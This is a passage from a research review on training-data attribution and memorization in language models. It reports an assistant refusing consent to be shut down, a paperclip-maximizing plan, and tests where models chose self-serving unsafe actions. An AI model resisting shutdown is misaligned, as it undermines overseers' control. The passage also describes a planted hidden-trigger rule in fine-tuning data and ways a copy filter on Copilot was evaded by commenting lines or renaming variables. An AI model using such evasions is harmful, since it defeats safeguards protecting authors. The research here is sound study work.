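*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) tests a new attribution method of the same name on this benchmark. The method approximates a neural network with a much simpler model whose dependence on each training example is easy to calculate, and it compresses the gradients to save time. The researchers fine-tuned a language model with 300 million weights.

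A method scores 1 on a fact if its top-ranked text states the fact, 1/2 if the first such text comes second, 1/10 if it comes tenth, and so on. BM25, a simple word-matching method, averaged 0.77 and TRAK averaged 0.42, so BM25 was much better at finding texts that state the fact.

Park and colleagues then tested which texts the model needed. They took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly, removed texts from the fine-tuning data, and fine-tuned again:

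| Texts removed | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Those TRAK ranked highest | 34% |
| Those BM25 ranked highest | 10% |
| Those that state the fact, according to the benchmark | 12% |

Removing the texts that state each fact left the model able to answer most of the questions, and removing the texts that TRAK had picked did almost three times as much damage. If the model had learned each fact from the texts that state it, removing those texts should have done the most damage.

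The researchers suggest three explanations. The benchmark may have missed some texts that state the facts, though they doubt this could explain the whole difference. The model may also combine facts. From "The largest pyramid is in Giza" and "Giza is a city in Egypt", it could work out which country has the largest pyramid, although neither sentence states the answer. Or it may learn from the form of a sentence. "A person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian" could help it answer that a person from Korea is Korean.

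Another explanation is the model's earlier training. The model had already trained on a collection that includes all of Wikipedia, and Akyürek and colleagues point out that it may have been close to giving some of the right answers before fine-tuning began. If so, it may have first learned a fact from a text that states it, and removing such texts from the fine-tuning data could not undo that. The experiment therefore shows what the model needed from fine-tuning, but not where it first encountered the fact.

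To avoid this problem, Akyürek and colleagues also tested invented facts, for example that "entity-3300" was written in "entity-CMXCVII". The model could not have known these beforehand or inferred them from other facts, so it must have learned them from the texts that stated them. The researchers also varied the wording, for instance by switching between Arabic and Roman numerals, so BM25 had fewer shared words to match.

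Here an earlier gradient-based method, TracIn, did better than BM25. With its best settings and a limited set of candidates, it ranked a correct text first every time. Of the texts it ranked in the top ten, 99.5% stated the fact, compared with 52% for BM25. Gradients can therefore identify supporting texts when those texts must be the cause. They may have done worse on real facts partly because the model had learned many of those facts in other ways.

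### One more step of training

Retraining takes too much computation for most large models. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) used a test that needs less, called tail-patching, on a model with 8 billion weights that they had trained on 160 billion tokens of web text. They trained the finished model for one more step on a single text and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed.

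They used it to evaluate TrackStar, their own attribution method. TrackStar also compares gradients corrected for curvature, but it first scales them to the same length so that texts with unusually large gradients don't dominate the ranking. For each of 5,415 facts, the researchers tail-patched each method's ten highest-ranked texts. The methods searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences in one experiment and all 365 million passages of the training data in another. The table also gives each method's score for finding texts that state the fact, calculated as in the TRAK experiment.

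| Texts | Searched | Score for finding the fact | Change in probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrackStar's | Wikipedia sentences | 0.365 | +0.90% |
| BM25's | Wikipedia sentences | 0.592 | +0.41% |
| Those that state the fact | Wikipedia sentences | – | +0.52% |
| TrackStar's | All training data | 0.338 | +2.11% |
| BM25's | All training data | 0.687 | +0.83% |

As in the TRAK experiment, BM25 was better at finding the fact, but the texts it found had less effect on the model.

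Tail-patching measures how much the finished model would learn from a text, which can differ from how much it learned from that text during training. If the model has already learned a fact thoroughly from texts that state it, another such text has little to add. The low figure for those texts is therefore weaker evidence than a retraining experiment would provide. The TRAK experiment did use retraining and supported the same conclusion, though with a much smaller model and only for fine-tuning.

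### How can a text teach a fact it doesn't state?

In one example from Chang and colleagues, the model correctly answered that a man named Alemayehu Shumye had died in Addis Ababa. The top passage TrackStar found was about a different man, Alemayehu Mariam, a political scientist in California. The researchers suggest that in such cases the model hasn't learned about the person, and its answer is a guess based on associations between names and nationalities. Because the guess is correct, the model appears to have learned about Shumye's life when it may have used only his name, much as the horse classifier used a copyright tag.

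In another case, the question was about a man's native language, and the top passage gave only his birthplace, Amsterdam, which makes "Dutch" a reasonable guess. Other passages had no apparent connection to the answer. For the model's answer that Cadillac was formed in Detroit, for example, TrackStar's top passage was an advertisement for a podcast about comics. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a passage influenced the answer.

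Only 7.1% of the passages TrackStar retrieved for 1,592 wrong answers supported the model's answer, and many of those answers were not really wrong. For instance, the benchmark listed Ricky Gervais's occupation as "comedian", and the model said "actor". More often, the passages matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests that the model was guessing from partial information. A model's false statement is therefore fairly weak evidence that its training data contained the same statement, although a word search might have found more such texts than TrackStar did.

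The gap between support and influence seems to narrow as models improve. Chang and colleagues compared models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion weights at different stages of training. The texts that TrackStar ranked highest stated the fact more often when the model was larger or had trained longer. They infer that more capable models rely more on texts that state the facts. Even for the largest model, though, such texts had less effect than the ones TrackStar ranked highest, and that model got only 32.4% of the facts in the full collection right. The gap may be smaller for today's best models, which are far more capable, if the trend extends to them.

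### From shared words to shared themes

Word matching works well for facts because a text that states a fact usually has to name the people or places involved. Opinions, plans and refusals can resemble a training text in theme without sharing any distinctive words with it.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) estimated which training texts made replies from an early version of Anthropic's assistant more likely. They studied models with up to 52 billion weights. The most influential texts for a model with 810 million weights usually shared a phrase with the reply and little else, while those for the largest model shared the reply's theme.

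| Reply | Influential text, 810 million weights | Influential text, 52 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Objects to being shut down | A history of Anglican churches in America, which had grown used to "existing" under their own authority | A scene in which the computer Hal asks its human colleagues why they can't stay |
| Gives a plan for making as many paperclips as possible | The word "paper" repeated over and over | A discussion of how a powerful AI might hide its abilities to protect itself |
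| Rejects a deal to trade some harmlessness for helpfulness | A comment about parody that contains the phrase "race to the bottom" | A discussion of how to design safe goals for AI agents |

For simple factual questions, influential texts often contained the answer at every model size, so theme matters more for some outputs than for others.

A text can also state the right fact and have little estimated influence. BM25 gives "The first President of the United States was George Washington" and "George Washington was the first President of the United States" the same score because it ignores word order. But when the model has to complete "The first President of the United States was", only the first sentence, which has the words in that order, has much estimated influence.

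Order also mattered for translation. For a reply that translated English into Chinese, a training text with English sentences followed by their Chinese translations had an influence of 0.116. Reversing the order reduced the influence to 0.030, not much more than the 0.020 for the Chinese text alone. Influence functions estimate the effect of small changes around the final weights, so they could miss a more gradual process by which models learn to use facts in either order.

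### Where did the objection to being shut down come from?

In the shutdown exchange, a user told the assistant that an experiment was over and asked for its consent to be shut down. The assistant refused, saying that it enjoyed "living and learning". It may have copied a line from a story, imitated the way fictional machines behave, or reasoned that being shut down would prevent it from achieving some goal.

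Grosse and colleagues found no nearly identical sentences in the training data, even though their search favored texts that shared words with the reply, so copying is unlikely. Besides the scene with Hal, the top texts for the largest model included a story about a man close to death in a desert and a monologue by someone with several chronic illnesses. Both are about struggling to keep going, though neither is about AI. The researchers conclude that the model was imitating examples at an abstract level.

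The researchers acknowledge that the texts are only weak evidence against planning. If the model had learned to plan, it might have learned from so many texts that none stood out. Stories about survival could then still have topped the list, because they share the reply's subject however the model produced the reply.

The scene with Hal is also far from a full explanation of the reply. If a text has an influence of 1, adding another copy of it to the training data would multiply the probability of the whole reply by about 2.7. With an influence of 0.1, another copy would make the reply about 11% more likely. The researchers plotted influences for eight of the largest model's outputs and found none above 1 and few above 0.1. A reply of several sentences is so improbable to begin with that many texts must have contributed to it.

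The assistant that gave this reply had been fine-tuned, but the researchers calculated influence for the model as it was before fine-tuning, so no fine-tuning example could appear in the results. They also searched only a fraction of the earlier training data and may have missed texts with more influence than the ones they found.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) later tested the broader idea with control models. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, changing only the material about AI. For one model, they removed most discussion of AI, including stories about characters like Hal. They trained two others on the full data plus millions of artificial documents, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other. They then described situations to the models, such as designing their own successors, and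 asked them to choose between a safe action and one that served the AI's own interests.

| Training data | Chose the unsafe action, situations like those in the added documents | Chose the unsafe action, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Full data | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

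This is more direct evidence that texts about AI affect how a model acts when it plays the part of an AI. But guessing would give 50%, so the model trained on the full data had no strong preference for unsafe actions, and removing discussion of AI led to a preference for safe ones. The filter also flagged about 9% of the main training data, which included far more than science fiction, so we can't tell from this result how much stories like Hal's matter. The story of the man in the desert would probably have passed through the filter because it isn't about AI.

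The experiment also suggests that leaving fine-tuning out of the calculations, as Grosse and colleagues did, could matter. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same assistant training. The model trained on documents about well-behaved AI still made the fewest unsafe choices. But the one trained on documents about badly behaved AI now made fewer unsafe choices than the model trained on the full data, although it had made more before the assistant training. So a text that makes a behavior more likely before fine-tuning may not do so in the finished assistant.

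### Do similar pictures cause a generated picture?

People tend to look for the source of a generated picture by finding the training pictures that look most like it. Programs called image encoders automate this by converting each picture into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists.

*Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, 2026) compared two encoders, CLIP and DINO, with methods that estimate the influence of training examples. For a generated picture of someone skateboarding, the encoders and the influence methods all ranked skateboarding scenes as the top matches. The encoders had no information about how the image generator worked, so plausible matches like these are not evidence that a method has found the training examples that caused the output.

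To test whether the matches mattered, the researchers removed them and retrained:

1. Train a diffusion model and generate 20 pictures.
2. For each picture, have a method choose the 2% of training pictures that it ranks highest.
3. Remove all the chosen pictures and train a new model from scratch.
4. Generate the 20 pictures again from the same starting noise, and measure how much they have changed.

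When the researchers removed random pictures instead, the new model generated almost the same 20 pictures as before. In the table, 0.5 means that a method's removals could not be told apart from random ones by how much the pictures changed, and 1 means that they always could. TID is the researchers' own gradient-based method, and DAS is an older one.

| Training pictures | CLIP | DINO | DAS | TID |
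|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.613 | 0.631 | 0.762 | 0.835 |
| ArtBench-10 (artworks) | 0.590 | 0.567 | 0.804 | 0.889 |
| MS-COCO (photographs with captions) | 0.704 | 0.731 | 0.733 | 0.783 |

Removing similar pictures usually had some effect, but the effect was very small for the artworks. The generated pictures became about 4% less similar to the originals, compared with 2% to 3% after random removal and 19% after TID's removals. This fits the earlier experiment in which two models trained on entirely different photographs generated nearly the same faces. If a model can learn the same thing from many other pictures, it may not need the ones that look most like its output.

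The encoders were at a slight disadvantage because they often selected the same training pictures for several of the 20 outputs and so removed fewer in total. On the artworks, CLIP removed about 21% of the data and TID about 29%. But the number removed can't be the main reason the results differed, since random removal took out 33% and had the least effect.

Similarity was a better guide for MS-COCO, where DINO did about as well as DAS on the average of four measures of how much a picture changed. Both encoders even beat TID on one of these measures, which used CLIP to compare what the pictures depict. Removing the most similar photographs may therefore be a good way to change a generated picture's subject, even when other photographs matter more for its composition and details.

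Park and colleagues found a larger gap in a model that learns to match photographs with captions. For each photograph and caption they tested, they removed 400 training examples, less than 0.5% of the data. Removing the examples most similar to the pair, by the model's own measure, reduced the match by 0.11, on a scale where a perfect match is 1. Removing the examples TRAK selected reduced it by 0.36. For a photograph of giraffes, the most similar examples all showed giraffes, but TRAK tended to select examples whose captions included the phrase "a couple of animals", whether or not they showed giraffes. For another photograph, TRAK estimated that the most similar training example, a picture of a polar bear, had made it harder for the model to learn the right caption.

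## How are claims about the influence of training data checked?

To check a claim that particular examples influenced a model, researchers have to change the training data and see how the model changes. An attribution method always produces a ranking, and the examples at the top usually look plausible whether or not they had any effect. Park and colleagues call looking through these examples a useful but unreliable sanity check. In their experiments, methods that compare gradients or a model's internal activity often found convincing matches, but their scores were almost useless for predicting how the model would change if it had different training data.

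### Removing examples

The most direct test is to remove one training example, retrain the model and measure how much the output changes. Repeating this for many examples gives a reference ranking of their influence, which can be compared with the ranking from the method being checked.

A single training example usually has a tiny effect that is hard to distinguish from chance differences between training runs. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) reports that on ImageNet, even the reference rankings can be noisy and inaccurate.

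Removing one example also fails when the data is redundant. Each of 200 copies of a paragraph would get a score near zero, even though the model learned the paragraph from them.

Removing a method's top-ranked examples together avoids this problem if the method ranks all the copies highly. The experiments with facts and generated pictures in the previous section used this test. It can show that the removed examples mattered as a group, but not that each one did, since a few of them could account for the whole effect. It also doesn't test the rest of the ranking. Removing a lot of data can make a model worse at everything, so researchers need to compare the result with random removal and check outputs that should not have changed.

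### Planting examples

Researchers can also plant training examples that teach a particular behavior and check whether a method finds them. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions, 500 of which taught it a hidden rule by pairing a wrong answer with a "Review Set" label and a note that a "calibration protocol" was active. Another 500 had the same note but a "Practice Set" label and the right answer. The fine-tuned model gave the planted wrong answer to 80.9% of new questions that had both the "Review Set" label and the note.

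Some methods found the planted examples much better than others. Planted examples made up about 95% of the top 250 ranked by TracIn, a gradient-based method, at its best settings. The figure was 27% for TRAK's best result and 10% for random selection. Retraining without the 500 examples that TracIn ranked highest reduced the rate of planted answers to 5.3%, compared with 5.0% when the 500 planted examples themselves were removed. Accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed in the TracIn test, so the removal had not simply damaged the model.

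A method can find planted examples by their wording without detecting any influence. The harmless questions with the same note help reveal when this happens. A method based on similar internal activity wrongly flagged 21% of these questions, about twice as many as random selection did.

Planted examples are also easier to find than most real influences because they closely resemble each other and conflict with the rest of the data. A model's knowledge of a city, or its way of declining a request, may come from thousands of texts with little in common. A method that finds planted examples may miss those texts.

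### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues introduced a test of a method's scores across the whole training set, the linear datamodeling score (LDS):

1. Choose many random subsets of the training data and train models on each.
2. Measure the output of interest in each model, such as how strongly it favors the right label for a certain picture.
3. Predict the output for each subset by adding up the method's scores for the examples in it.
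4. Rank the subsets by predicted output and by actual output, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

Suppose a method gives four training examples, A, B, C and D, the scores 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2. With invented outputs for five subsets, the test might look like this:

| Subset | Predicted output | Actual output | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and D | 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 2 |
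| B and D | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.7 | 2 | 1 |
| A and D | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 1.4 | 3 | 3 |
| B and C | 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 | 2.0 | 4 | 5 |
| A and C | 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 | 1.8 | 5 | 4 |

Four of the ranks are off by one, so the squared differences add up to 4. With m subsets and no ties,

LDS = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (m × (m² − 1)) = 1 − 24 / 120 = 0.8

A perfect ranking scores 1, and an unrelated one scores about 0. Only the order matters, so the predicted outputs all being too low doesn't affect the score.

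In their main experiments, Park and colleagues used 100 random subsets, each containing half the training data. They trained five models on each subset and averaged the models' outputs, then averaged the LDS over 2,000 test examples. The table gives some of their results for image classifiers and for QNLI, the task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question.

| Task | TRAK | TracIn | Influence functions |
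|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures) | 0.271 | 0.056 | 0.037 |
| ImageNet (larger pictures) | 0.188 | 0.008 | 0.037 |
| QNLI (questions and sentences) | 0.416 | 0.077 | 0.114 |

The comparison somewhat favors TRAK. Its scores were averages over 10 to 100 trained models, while several of the other results came from a single model. The influence functions also covered only the last layer of each network, because the calculation failed when the researchers included more.

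### What can such a score tell us about one output?

TRAK's correlation of 0.271 on CIFAR-10 is real but weak. For example, TRAK could be used to predict which of two random halves of the training data will produce a model that is more confident about a certain picture. If predictions and outputs are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.27 means the prediction will be right about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The accuracy could be higher or lower for any particular picture, since 0.271 is an average.

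This doesn't justify saying that a model called a picture a horse because of the training picture TRAK ranked first, but the top of the ranking can still be useful. In the fact-tracing experiment, removing TRAK's top-ranked texts did more damage than removing the texts that stated the fact. A method can correctly identify a few influential examples even if its scores for thousands of others are mostly noise.

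The LDS also measures how well a method predicts the average of several training runs, not the particular model that produced the output. Park and colleagues point out that training data can't, by definition, explain differences caused by random starting weights. If one run gives an unusual answer and most other runs on the same data don't, chance may explain much of the difference.

A good LDS is also weak evidence about text that occurs many times in the data. If a paragraph has ten copies, a random half of a large dataset leaves out all ten only about one time in a thousand. The 100 subsets would probably all contain at least one copy, so the test would not show what happens when the model never sees the paragraph. Adding up scores also fails when either of two texts is enough to teach a fact. Removing one text then has no effect, but removing both has a large effect, and no pair of fixed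 scores can represent this.

### Correcting for noise between training runs

Chance differences between training runs make attribution methods look worse than they are. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, use a classical formula to show by how much:

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ / R)

R is the number of models trained on each subset. λ is the variance in the output due to chance divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. The estimated λ is 3.43 for a CIFAR-10 classifier, 0.19 for a language model fine-tuned on QNLI and 0.39 for GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles.

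On CIFAR-10, even a perfect method would reach a correlation of only about 0.77 with five models per subset, and 0.48 with one. By the same formula, TRAK's correlation of 0.27 would rise to about 0.35 without noise. In the example of the two halves, the prediction would then be right about 62% of the time.

Training more models per subset reduces the noise but takes more compute. Vary and colleagues train as few as two models on each subset. Since both models have the same data, any difference between them is due to chance. Averaging over all the subsets gives an estimate of the noise, which they then subtract. This method was as accurate as the usual score, which is based on five models per subset, with two to five times fewer retrainings.

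They also corrected a bias from using a limited number of subsets. On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with the correction gave as accurate a result as 96 without it. These corrections reduce the computation needed to measure how good a method is, without improving the method itself.

### Why influence functions can fail in deep networks

Influence functions avoid retraining, but the calculation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that removing an example moves this point only slightly. Both assumptions can hold for simple models, but a deep network's loss has many low points, and retraining may lead to a different one.

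Basu and colleagues tested this with networks so small that they could calculate the curvature exactly. The networks learned to identify species of iris from measurements of the flowers. The rank correlation between the estimated influences and those found by retraining was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and making networks deeper also made the estimates much worse. In larger networks trained on images, the accuracy of the estimates varied greatly from one test image to another.

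These results are good evidence that success on one network doesn't carry over to another, but later versions of the method have done better. Vary and colleagues obtained an LDS of 0.464 with influence functions on GPT-2 with 124 million weights. They used EK-FAC, the more accurate curvature approximation that Grosse and colleagues had used for Anthropic's models, and averaged over ten trained models. Their test and task differed from the earlier ones, so their result doesn't contradict the earlier failures.

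Influence functions may also be good estimates of something other than the effect of retraining. In 2022, Bae and colleagues found that the estimates often disagree with retraining but can match the proximal Bregman response function, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) recounts. This function starts from the finished model and makes one training example count slightly more or less. It then finds the best new model weights, with a penalty for moving far from the old ones or changing the model's outputs on the rest of the training data.

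The response function measures how sensitive the finished model is to an example, which is useful for finding mislabeled data, but it doesn't measure counterfactual dependence. An author who wants to know how a model would have turned out without a certain book needs an estimate of the result of retraining from scratch without it.

### Different questions, different rankings

Li and colleagues show that this problem is more general. To say how much an example influenced a model, researchers have to choose a behavior to measure, a change to make to the example, and a training process that follows the change. Different choices can produce different rankings of the examples, even if every calculation is exact.

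The test used a simple classifier for pictures of clothing. Its loss has a single lowest point, so influences could be calculated accurately rather than roughly estimated. The test compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Choice | Alternatives compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
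|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior | The loss, or the right label's lead over the strongest wrong one | 0.747 | 87% |
| Behavior | The loss, or the raw score for the right label | 0.408 | 70% |
| Change | Removing the example, or giving it more weight | 0.771 to 0.980 | 89% to 99% |
| Training | One step, or moving to the new lowest point | 0.043 | 52% |

The last row matters most for interpreting other studies. Tests that train a finished model for one more step take little compute, but in this experiment their rankings of examples were almost unrelated to those from a calculation that let the model reach its new loss minimum. In a small neural network trained on CIFAR-10, the corresponding tau was 0.058.

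The choice of behavior had large effects in a language model too. In another experiment with Qwen3-8B, 500 training examples had wrong answers and another 500 had explanations copied from other questions. When the methods measured influence on the answer, they found the examples with wrong answers well, with average precision between 0.64 and 0.94. When they measured influence on the explanation, average precision for those same examples fell to between 0.11 and 0.13, barely above the 0.10 expected from chance. The pattern was reversed for the copied explanations, which the methods found better when they measured influence on the explanation. A claim that a text influenced a reply is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which part of the reply.

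No single setting was best for every method. On images with wrong labels, TracIn did better when it used the raw score for the right label instead of the loss, while a version of influence functions did worse with the same change. This comparison was possible because the wrong labels were known. Someone investigating a real model wouldn't have that information, and could try several settings until one pointed to the training examples they expected.

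### Testing attribution on language models

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that tests attribution methods on three practical tasks: selecting useful training data, finding unsafe examples, and finding texts that support a fact. No method was best at all three, and simpler methods often did as well or better.

To test the search for unsafe examples, they hid fewer than 100 of them among about 10,000 ordinary conversations. A harder version added conversations in which the assistant safely refused a harmful request. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if a method ranks every unsafe example above all the safe ones. The first two methods used Llama 3.1 8B.

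| Method | Ordinary conversations | Safe refusals added |
|---|---|---|
| Similar internal activity | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS (gradient-based) | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| WildGuard (classifier for unsafe text) | 0.827 | 0.817 |

The first two methods often mistook the refusals for unsafe examples because the two looked similar. WildGuard rarely made this mistake, but it doesn't measure influence. It flags unsafe text whether or not the model learned anything from it. This part of the benchmark therefore tests how well a method finds a certain kind of text, which is not quite the same as finding what caused the model's behavior. In a separate test, the researchers removed the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest and retrained the model, which made it safer.

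For facts, the researchers tried to remove the advantage that word searches get from shared names by replacing names in the supporting texts with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, so that the texts consistently taught a false fact. With Llama 3.1 8B, a method that compares gradients then placed about 63% of the supporting texts in its top 50, while the word search BM25 placed 31%. But comparing the model's internal activity worked just as well, so this result isn't evidence that gradients are needed.

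### Can small models stand in for large ones?

Jiao and colleagues consider it infeasible to extend the LDS to larger language models. The standard design requires 500 training runs, each on half of the data, which together take about as much compute as training on the full dataset 250 times. Even a fivefold reduction would leave the equivalent of 50 full runs. No developer is likely to use that much compute to check attributions for a frontier model, so the evidence has to come from smaller models or from proxies such as one more step of training.

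Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) give the best argument for using small models. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, they trained language models of different sizes on ten selections of data, then measured how well the models predicted six sets of test texts. The selections that worked better for each test were generally much the same for models with 57 million weights as for models with 760 million, although the small ones took 1/175 as much computation to train. On some tests, the small models were useful proxies even though their answers were no better than random guesses, because their losses still rose and fell with the training data in the same way as those of the larger models.

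The researchers also calculated TRAK scores on small image classifiers and used them to predict the behavior of a large one. On ImageNet, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19, even when the classifier used for scoring was 1,000 times smaller. If this holds for language models, a developer could use a small model to attribute a large model's outputs and lose very little accuracy.

There are reasons to doubt that this agreement between small and large models extends to frontier models. The largest language model in the study had only 760 million weights. Agreement was already poor on two sets of questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA, when the small model had 40 million weights and required 370 times less computation than the largest. The main comparison also covered only whole collections of data and average performance. For individual questions in SQuAD, small and large models often disagreed, and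 a claim that one web page influenced one reply is even more specific.

The ImageNet result is only somewhat reassuring, because 0.21 is a weak correlation to begin with. The small classifier preserved most of the influence TRAK could detect, but that may be only the part that is easy to predict at any model size. Khaddaj and colleagues acknowledge that better attribution methods might behave differently.

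Large models can also learn things, such as long passages of books, that small ones don't learn from the same data. A small model's failure to recite a page is therefore weak evidence of what a larger one needed to recite it. In the study by Grosse and colleagues, using the small model to attribute the largest model's replies would mostly have identified texts that shared a phrase with the reply rather than its theme.

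A developer can use small models to predict how leaving out a whole source will affect a larger model, then test the prediction by training the larger model once without that source. A big enough effect would be visible in a single run. This wouldn't work for a single web page, because its effect would usually be smaller than the difference between two runs on identical data.

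## If no trace appears in the output, has the model learned nothing from the source?

A missing artifact is evidence that a model didn't learn from a source only if learning from it would probably have produced the artifact. Suppose someone tests one random passage from a novel and the model fails to recite it. In the study of 200 pirated books described earlier, two large Llama models could recite less than 2% of most of the books, even though both had trained on the collection the books came from. A model that had trained on such a novel would therefore fail the test about 98% of the time, and a model that hadn't would fail almost every time:

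likelihood ratio = P(no recitation if trained on the novel) / P(no recitation if not) ≈ 0.98 / 1 = 0.98

A ratio this close to 1 provides almost no evidence either way. Developers can also deliberately make recitation rarer, which makes its absence even weaker evidence.

### Filters that block exact copies

One approach is to compare the output with the training data and block any matches. GitHub's programming assistant Copilot has an option to block suggestions that match about 150 characters of public code. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, tested this option on a famous function from the video game Quake that quickly calculates an inverse square root.

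When they gave Copilot the start of the function, the filter blocked the rest. When they put Python's comment symbol in front of each line, Copilot produced the entire function with the symbol on every line. It also produced the function when they translated the variable names into French, and it continued the French naming. Some copies got past the filter without such tricks because Copilot had changed the capitalization or spacing or made small errors.

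The researchers then built a stricter filter for GPT-Neo, whose training data is public. If a token would complete a 10-gram that occurs at least ten times in the training data, the filter sets that token's probability to zero and the model has to use another one. This made the output much less similar to the original texts on average. But in some cases the model changed a token about once every ten tokens, for example by replacing "and" with "&", and otherwise continued the original.

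Counting only exact copies also understates memorization when there is no filter. Ippolito and colleagues counted up to twice as many passages as memorized when they included close copies, though they warn that a human reader might not consider all of these copies.

Unlike filters, some other methods change the model's weights, and it is harder to tell what remains after them.

### Training a model to prefer paraphrases

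Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, trained language models to recite less:

1. Give the model the first 64 tokens of each of a million web documents, and keep the 16,000 passages that it continues most accurately.
2. Have another model paraphrase these passages.
3. Train the first model to make each paraphrase more probable relative to the original.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. A passage counted as recited if the output matched more than half of it, in the right order. The last column, discussed at the end of this section, is for a version that the researchers trained to forget a set of books.

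| Measure | Before | After ParaPO | After unlearning books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web passages recited | 33.4% | 21.6% | 28.2% |
| Book passages recited | 15.6% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| 11-grams in creative writing that match a large public dataset | 17.3% | 12.9% | 16.9% |
| Openings of well-known books and poems recited on request | 26.5% | 1.5% | 17.0% |
| General knowledge questions answered correctly | 64.0% | 61.2% | 63.9% |

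A second experiment gives some evidence about what remains in the weights. The researchers trained the chat model Tulu 3 8B to prefer the originals when its instructions included "Copying: Yes" and the paraphrases when they included "Copying: No". The original model recited 28.0% of the requested openings. The retrained model recited 27.5% with "Yes" and 10.5% with "No". Because the weights were the same under both instructions, the retrained model must still have encoded many of the openings it failed to recite with "No".

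This doesn't settle what happened in the first experiment, where the training never rewarded recitation. That model may still encode the openings it no longer recites, or the training may have damaged what it had learned.

Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether a model could still answer questions about the passages it had stopped reciting. Scores on general-knowledge questions dropped only slightly, which suggests that ParaPO leaves most knowledge intact, but those questions weren't about the passages. The researchers acknowledge that ParaPO doesn't target other kinds of memorization, such as reproducing a book's events, characters or style in different words.

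### Leaving tokens out of training

A developer can also try to prevent recitation from the start. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, proposed a method called goldfish loss. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to predict every token in a text, while goldfish loss skips some of them:

loss = average of −log P(token | preceding tokens), over the tokens that the method doesn't skip

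The model still uses the skipped tokens as context for predicting later ones, but it is never trained to predict the skipped tokens themselves. To reproduce the passage, it has to guess each skipped token, and a wrong guess usually makes its output diverge from the original.

Suppose a model has memorized a passage so well that it gives each token a probability of 0.999. It would recite 256 tokens without an error 77% of the time. If training had skipped every third token, and the model gave those tokens a probability of 0.95, it would succeed only about 1% of the time.

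The method has to skip the same tokens each time a passage appears, or the model will eventually learn all of them. It therefore determines whether to skip each token by applying a fixed formula to the tokens just before it.

In a deliberately extreme test, researchers trained Llama 2 7B on 100 Wikipedia articles 100 times each. The model recited 84 of the articles after ordinary training, but none after training with a goldfish loss that skipped a quarter of the tokens.

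The goldfish model had still learned a great deal from its training texts. It scored 75% on a measure that compares the meaning of the output with that of the original, while a model that hadn't trained on the texts scored 5% and one with ordinary training scored 97%. The goldfish model was evidently producing something like paraphrases.

The texts also affected the model's predictions in ways that a statistical test could detect. In another experiment, Hans and colleagues trained models with 1.1 billion weights on a large body of web text and 2,000 Wikipedia passages, each repeated 50 times. The goldfish model's output resembled these passages hardly more than the output of a control model that had never seen them. But the passages were detectable with a test that compares how well the model predicts a text with how well ordinary file compression shrinks it. The test identified 88.5% of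 the passages and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of unseen ones.

### What did Apertus learn from the texts it couldn't recite?

In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) used goldfish loss on a much larger scale. They trained two open models from Swiss universities, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens, and the loss skipped only 2% of tokens. To test for recitation, they added passages from old books to the training data up to 128 times each, then compared the models' continuations with the next 500 tokens of the original text.

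On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the larger model's continuations averaged 0.178 for passages it had never seen and 0.188 for those it had seen 128 times. Even unrelated texts score about 0.18, because they share common words. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar test in which an ordinary model with 8 billion weights scored above 0.95 on most passages after 128 exposures, while goldfish models stayed below 0.4.

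Goldfish loss may not fully explain Apertus's result. The ordinary model trained on only about 80 billion tokens, so it saw each of these passages about once every 650 million tokens. For Apertus, the average gap between repeats was tens of billions of tokens, which gave it much more time to forget.

Apertus recited some texts. Of 10,672 passages, 22 had a similarity of at least 0.7, and all 22 came from widely copied works such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution. Copies of these works on the web have different line breaks, which change the tokens that the formula uses. Training therefore skipped different tokens in different copies, so the model could learn the whole passage from the copies combined.

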